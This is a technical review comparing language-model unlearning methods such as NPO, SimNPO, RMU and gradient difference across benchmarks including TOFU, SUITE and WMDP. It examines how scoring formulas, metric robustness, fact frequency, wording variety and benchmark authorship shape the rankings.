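SimNPO beat NPO in the TOFU tests in its own paper but did worse on reworded questions about real events. RMU held up best when the model got a second try at multiple-choice questions, yet it leaked every Challenger fact in SUITE. Uneven tuning explains part of these differences. The ranking can also change with the formula that combines the scores and with how the model first learned the facts.

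### One set of models, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B and allowed each method 27 tuning runs. They gave every model three scores between 0 and 1.

- Forgetting is high when four measures of remaining knowledge are low.
- Privacy is high when four membership tests give nearly the same results for the unlearned model as for the retain-only model.
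- Utility combines TOFU's utility score with the readability of the answers about forgotten authors.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.03.

The table ranks the same models in three ways. Dorna and colleagues published the first two, with and without the privacy score. The third uses the arithmetic mean of their three scores. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower probabilities for the words it should forget.

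| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Rank, all three scores | Rank without privacy | Rank, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4= | 2 | 3 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4= | 4 | 5= |
| Rejection tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 4= | 8 | 8 |
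| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 7 | 3 | 5= |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – | – |

Without the privacy score, gradient difference moves from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, although nothing about the models has changed.

The retain-only model, which represents perfect forgetting, has a forgetting score of only 0.31, presumably because a model can guess many of the words in an answer without knowing the fact. Gradient difference scores far higher, at 0.97. If privacy doesn't count, the retain-only model's other two scores combine to 0.47, and six of the eight methods beat it, so the ranking rewards methods for forgetting too much.

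The ranking that includes privacy has a different weakness. Developers rarely have a retain-only model, so Dorna and colleagues chose each method's best run by forgetting and utility alone. This favors runs that unlearn strongly, which do badly on privacy. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may therefore reflect how they selected the run as much as the objective. They warn that the selection procedure can change the ranking, and they leave open which procedure is right.

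### Which scores track knowledge

Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics. They trained 30 models on all the TOFU facts and 30 without the facts to be forgotten. Some models in the first group learned those facts from reworded answers or long biographies. Some in the second group trained on wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities, so a metric couldn't distinguish the two groups by the style of the text alone.

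A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher on it than a randomly chosen model without them. A metric no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

They then took about 400 unlearned models, kept those that still worked and that the metric rated as having forgotten, and changed them in two ways. First, they stored each weight in only 4 bits, which adds no knowledge, so the score should not rise. Second, they retrained the models for one pass on the forget set. If this raises the retain-only model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the metric is graded 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, because the unlearned model's quick recovery suggests that the metric had missed surviving knowledge.

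| Metric | Faithfulness | 4-bit weights | Retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization (share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio (a restated true answer against a false one) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
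| Four membership tests | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

There was no passing score, but the first four metrics in the table became the forgetting score in the ranking above. Extraction strength also came out best in Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison. The membership tests are good at identifying which models learned the facts, but they are unreliable after small changes to the weights, and three of them have the lowest overall scores of all 12 metrics. The privacy score, which affects the ranking most, is therefore based on the least robust measurements.

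These results all come from one small model and invented facts. Dorna and colleagues reworded TOFU's questions for these tests but used no reverse questions or other languages. A metric could do well here and still miss a fact that the model reveals only when asked in French.

### Scores on text derived from the forget set

A metric can also give a good score on the forget text but a worse one on other text that carries the same knowledge. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds stress-test sentences to look for this.

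1. Train a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Have the original model continue each sentence of the forget set.
3. Rephrase each continuation several times. Every round searches for wording that moves the sentence's average final-layer activation away from those of the forget sentences, then rewrites it using a mix of the two models' predictions that favors the trained copy.
4. Filter the results. Training on the forget set must have raised a sentence's likelihood by more than it did for the bottom quarter of forget sentences. The sentence must be at least 1.5 times as far from its 100 nearest forget sentences as a typical forget sentence is. It must also be fluent, meaning that the original model rates it as more likely than the bottom quarter of the forget set.

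One study tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Zephyr 7B on three forget sets: a fantasy novel, a collection of toxic comments and the WMDP biology texts. Unlearning each set from each model, once with NPO and once with RMU, produced 18 models. The study then compared seven metrics for each model on 100 stress-test sentences and 100 forget sentences, and counted a disagreement when the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation.

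| Metric | What it measures | Disagreements out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | How much of a sentence the model reproduces after an adversarial prompt | 16 |
| Likelihood | Probability of the sentence | 12 |
| zlib ratio | Likelihood compared with how far the text can be compressed | 12 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the sentence's least likely tokens | 11 |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for the model's other options at each token | 10 |
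| Orthogonalization | Likelihood after estimating and undoing the unlearning's change to the weights | 9 |
| Logit lens | Likelihood read from an earlier layer | 7 |

The forget set and the stress-test sentences gave different results in 77 of the 126 comparisons (61%). These included 38 of the 42 comparisons on the novel, 22 of 42 on WMDP and 17 of 42 on the toxic comments. In 68 of the 77 cases, the stress-test sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. On WMDP, however, they looked more forgotten by the zlib ratio for all six models.

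This fits the other evidence that forgetting fades with distance from the training text, but the 61% depends on the study's design. The filter is meant to keep sentences far from the forget set. When Jia and colleagues lowered the distance factor from 1.5 to 1 on Llama, most gaps fell below one standard deviation and some nearly vanished. They also had no retain-only model for comparison. Even a model never trained on the novel may assign a fluent sentence high probability, in which case the sentence's high score is correct.

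Their motivating example has a clearer problem. They trained Llama on 12 novels together with fan fiction, unlearned one novel with NPO, and ran a membership test on the fan fiction based on that novel. Passages further from the novel looked less forgotten. But the model had trained directly on the fan fiction, which wasn't in the forget set, so a working membership test should still detect it.

The stress test doesn't rank objectives either. NPO had 34 disagreements out of 63 and RMU had 43, but these are differences between two sets of text and don't show which method forgot more.

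### How often the model saw the fact

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, along with questions about half of them. One group of biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then used only question-answer pairs to make the models unlearn facts, and tested the models on both questions and half-finished biographies.

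With gradient ascent on the smallest model, scores on questions about people's employers fell below 20%, both for people the model had seen often and for those it had seen less often. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it still scored about 20 points higher on the people it had seen often. SimNPO showed the same pattern. Refusal training left the biography score at 98% or higher for both groups, so the model had learned to answer questions with "I don't know" but could still write the fact in a sentence.

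The team found a similar effect for real facts in OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact appear within 200 tokens of each other in that data. China and Beijing do so about 28 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. When unlearning did equal damage to the model's other abilities, capitals that often appeared with their countries were harder to unlearn than those that rarely did. The same held for book authors and assorted Wikipedia facts. Even when the model stopped answering reworded questions about frequent facts, it still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false version.

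Frequency changes the ranking of methods only if it hurts some more than others. Krishnan and colleagues didn't set out to rank the methods, but their results show that the comparison can depend on the test. Refusal training can look as good as gradient ascent when tested on questions but much worse when tested on biographies.

### How many wordings it learned

The number of wordings seems to work in the opposite direction. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) taught models the same invented facts in either one wording or three. They then unlearned some of them with gradient ascent or task vectors, a method that overtrains a copy of the model on the forget text and subtracts the resulting weight change.

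The main score compares how fast a model loses the knowledge it should forget and the knowledge it should keep as unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means both fall at the same rate, and higher is better. On unseen wordings, models that had learned three wordings did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons across three models and two datasets. Most gains were small. With Llama 3 8B and gradient ascent on the original training texts, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.62.

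This need not contradict the frequency result. Krishnan and colleagues' frequent biographies also came in many wordings, so their experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and variety. Repetition may strengthen a fact, while varied wording may tie its phrasings to the same weights, so that unlearning one phrasing carries over to the others.

Scores also depend on the text surrounding each fact. When Wu and colleagues taught facts in paragraphs that mixed forget and retain facts about the same person, most scores were close to 0.5, so unlearning hardly separated the two. Forgetting all the facts about a person instead raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing the paragraphs as separate single-fact sentences raised them by 0.09 to 0.14.

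TOFU, whose requests cover whole authors, is therefore an easier test than a request to forget only Tamsin Oduya's birthplace or Steve Jobs's illness.

### Implanted facts and model size

Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors only through fine-tuning before unlearning, usually from a single wording of each fact. In Wu and colleagues' version of the dataset, Llama 2 7B gave the training question-answer pairs an average probability of 0.99 but unseen rewordings only 0.12, so much of what it had learned was the wording. A method can do well by removing that wording, without showing that it could remove a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents.

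This is a plausible reason why SimNPO's lead over NPO on TOFU disappeared on real events. It is consistent with Deeb and Roger's warning that implanted facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is, but it hasn't been tested directly. A direct test would compare the same methods, tuned the same way, on implanted and natural facts in one model.

Benchmarks also differ in model size. Krishnan and colleagues compared models from 20 million to 210 million parameters. With gradient ascent and SimNPO, the larger models stopped answering questions while retaining more of the biographies, so question-answering tests alone would overrate unlearning more as models grow. Jia and colleagues found weaker forgetting in a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, but they reused their settings from the larger models. Dorna and colleagues ranked methods only on a 1-billion-parameter model, and their ranking may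 not hold at 8 billion.

### Average or worst case

Suppose two methods each leak on 10% of questions, averaged over all facts. With the first, every fact has a 10% chance of leaking each time someone asks about it. The second removes 90% of the facts completely and leaves the other 10% fully exposed. If a tester asks ten independent questions about each fact and counts the fact as leaked if any answer reveals it, the first method leaks about 65% of the facts (1 − 0.9^10) and the second leaks 10%. The methods therefore have the same average leak rate but very different worst-case rates.

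In SUITE, after training on direct questions only, RMU leaked less than NPO on direct questions but slightly more when leaks on any kind of question counted. The ranking didn't change with the measure in Skow and colleagues' language test, where gradient difference came first, SimNPO second and RMU third, both on the average over other languages and in each method's worst language.

### Benchmarks that arrived with a winner

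Several of the newer tests come from teams whose own method ranks first on them: JensUn on the rewording test, JensUn++ on SUITE, and ROCR on the four-format benchmark. The older WMDP paper likewise introduced both a benchmark and a method, RMU.

When the designers' own method ranks first on their benchmark, the results can still be right. A team that understands a weakness well enough to test for it may also be the first to fix it. But the designers know their own method best, and they chose the questions, the judge and the tuning budget.

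Some comparisons avoid the problem of researchers favoring their own objectives. Skow and colleagues tested SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU but had no stake in which won, because their own contribution, COVER, chooses training languages and can work with any objective. Farashah and colleagues compared existing objectives in ten languages, and Pan and Wang tested existing ones in conversation. Dorna and colleagues proposed no new method, though two of them also designed AltPO, which came joint fourth in their main ranking. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and ranked RMU first, ahead of SimNPO, which their lead author had helped to design.

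Even when a test's designers favor their own method, the order of the rival methods is still informative. For example, Singh and colleagues had nothing to gain from finding that SimNPO leaks more than NPO.

### Which positions hold

The table ranks five established objectives on the earlier tests and leaves out JensUn, JensUn++ and ROCR, which only their designers evaluated. In each column, 1 means the objective left the least knowledge accessible, and a dash means the team didn't report a comparable result. The SUITE column uses the training set with reverse questions.

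| Objective | Reworded questions (Singh) | All question types in SUITE (Peleg) | Multiple choice after training on plain questions (Ye) | Second try at multiple choice (Pan and Wang) | Question and answer in another language (Skow) | Does the position hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 1 | Reverses on second tries |
| NPO | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | Holds against SimNPO and DPO, reverses against gradient difference |
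| SimNPO | 4= | 3 | – | – | 2 | Holds behind gradient difference, reverses against RMU |
| RMU | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | 3 | Reverses, from first to last |
| DPO with refusals | 4= | – | 2 | – | – | Holds behind NPO |

Gradient difference's first-place results need the most caution, because the method often damaged the model's other abilities. The second-try column has a related problem, since its gradient difference and NPO models scored far lower on general knowledge than its RMU models.

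NPO's lead over SimNPO is steadier. It appears on reworded questions and across SUITE, though the same team, which designed neither method, ran both tests. In the TOFU ranking by Dorna and colleagues, NPO leads SimNPO only when the ranking excludes privacy.
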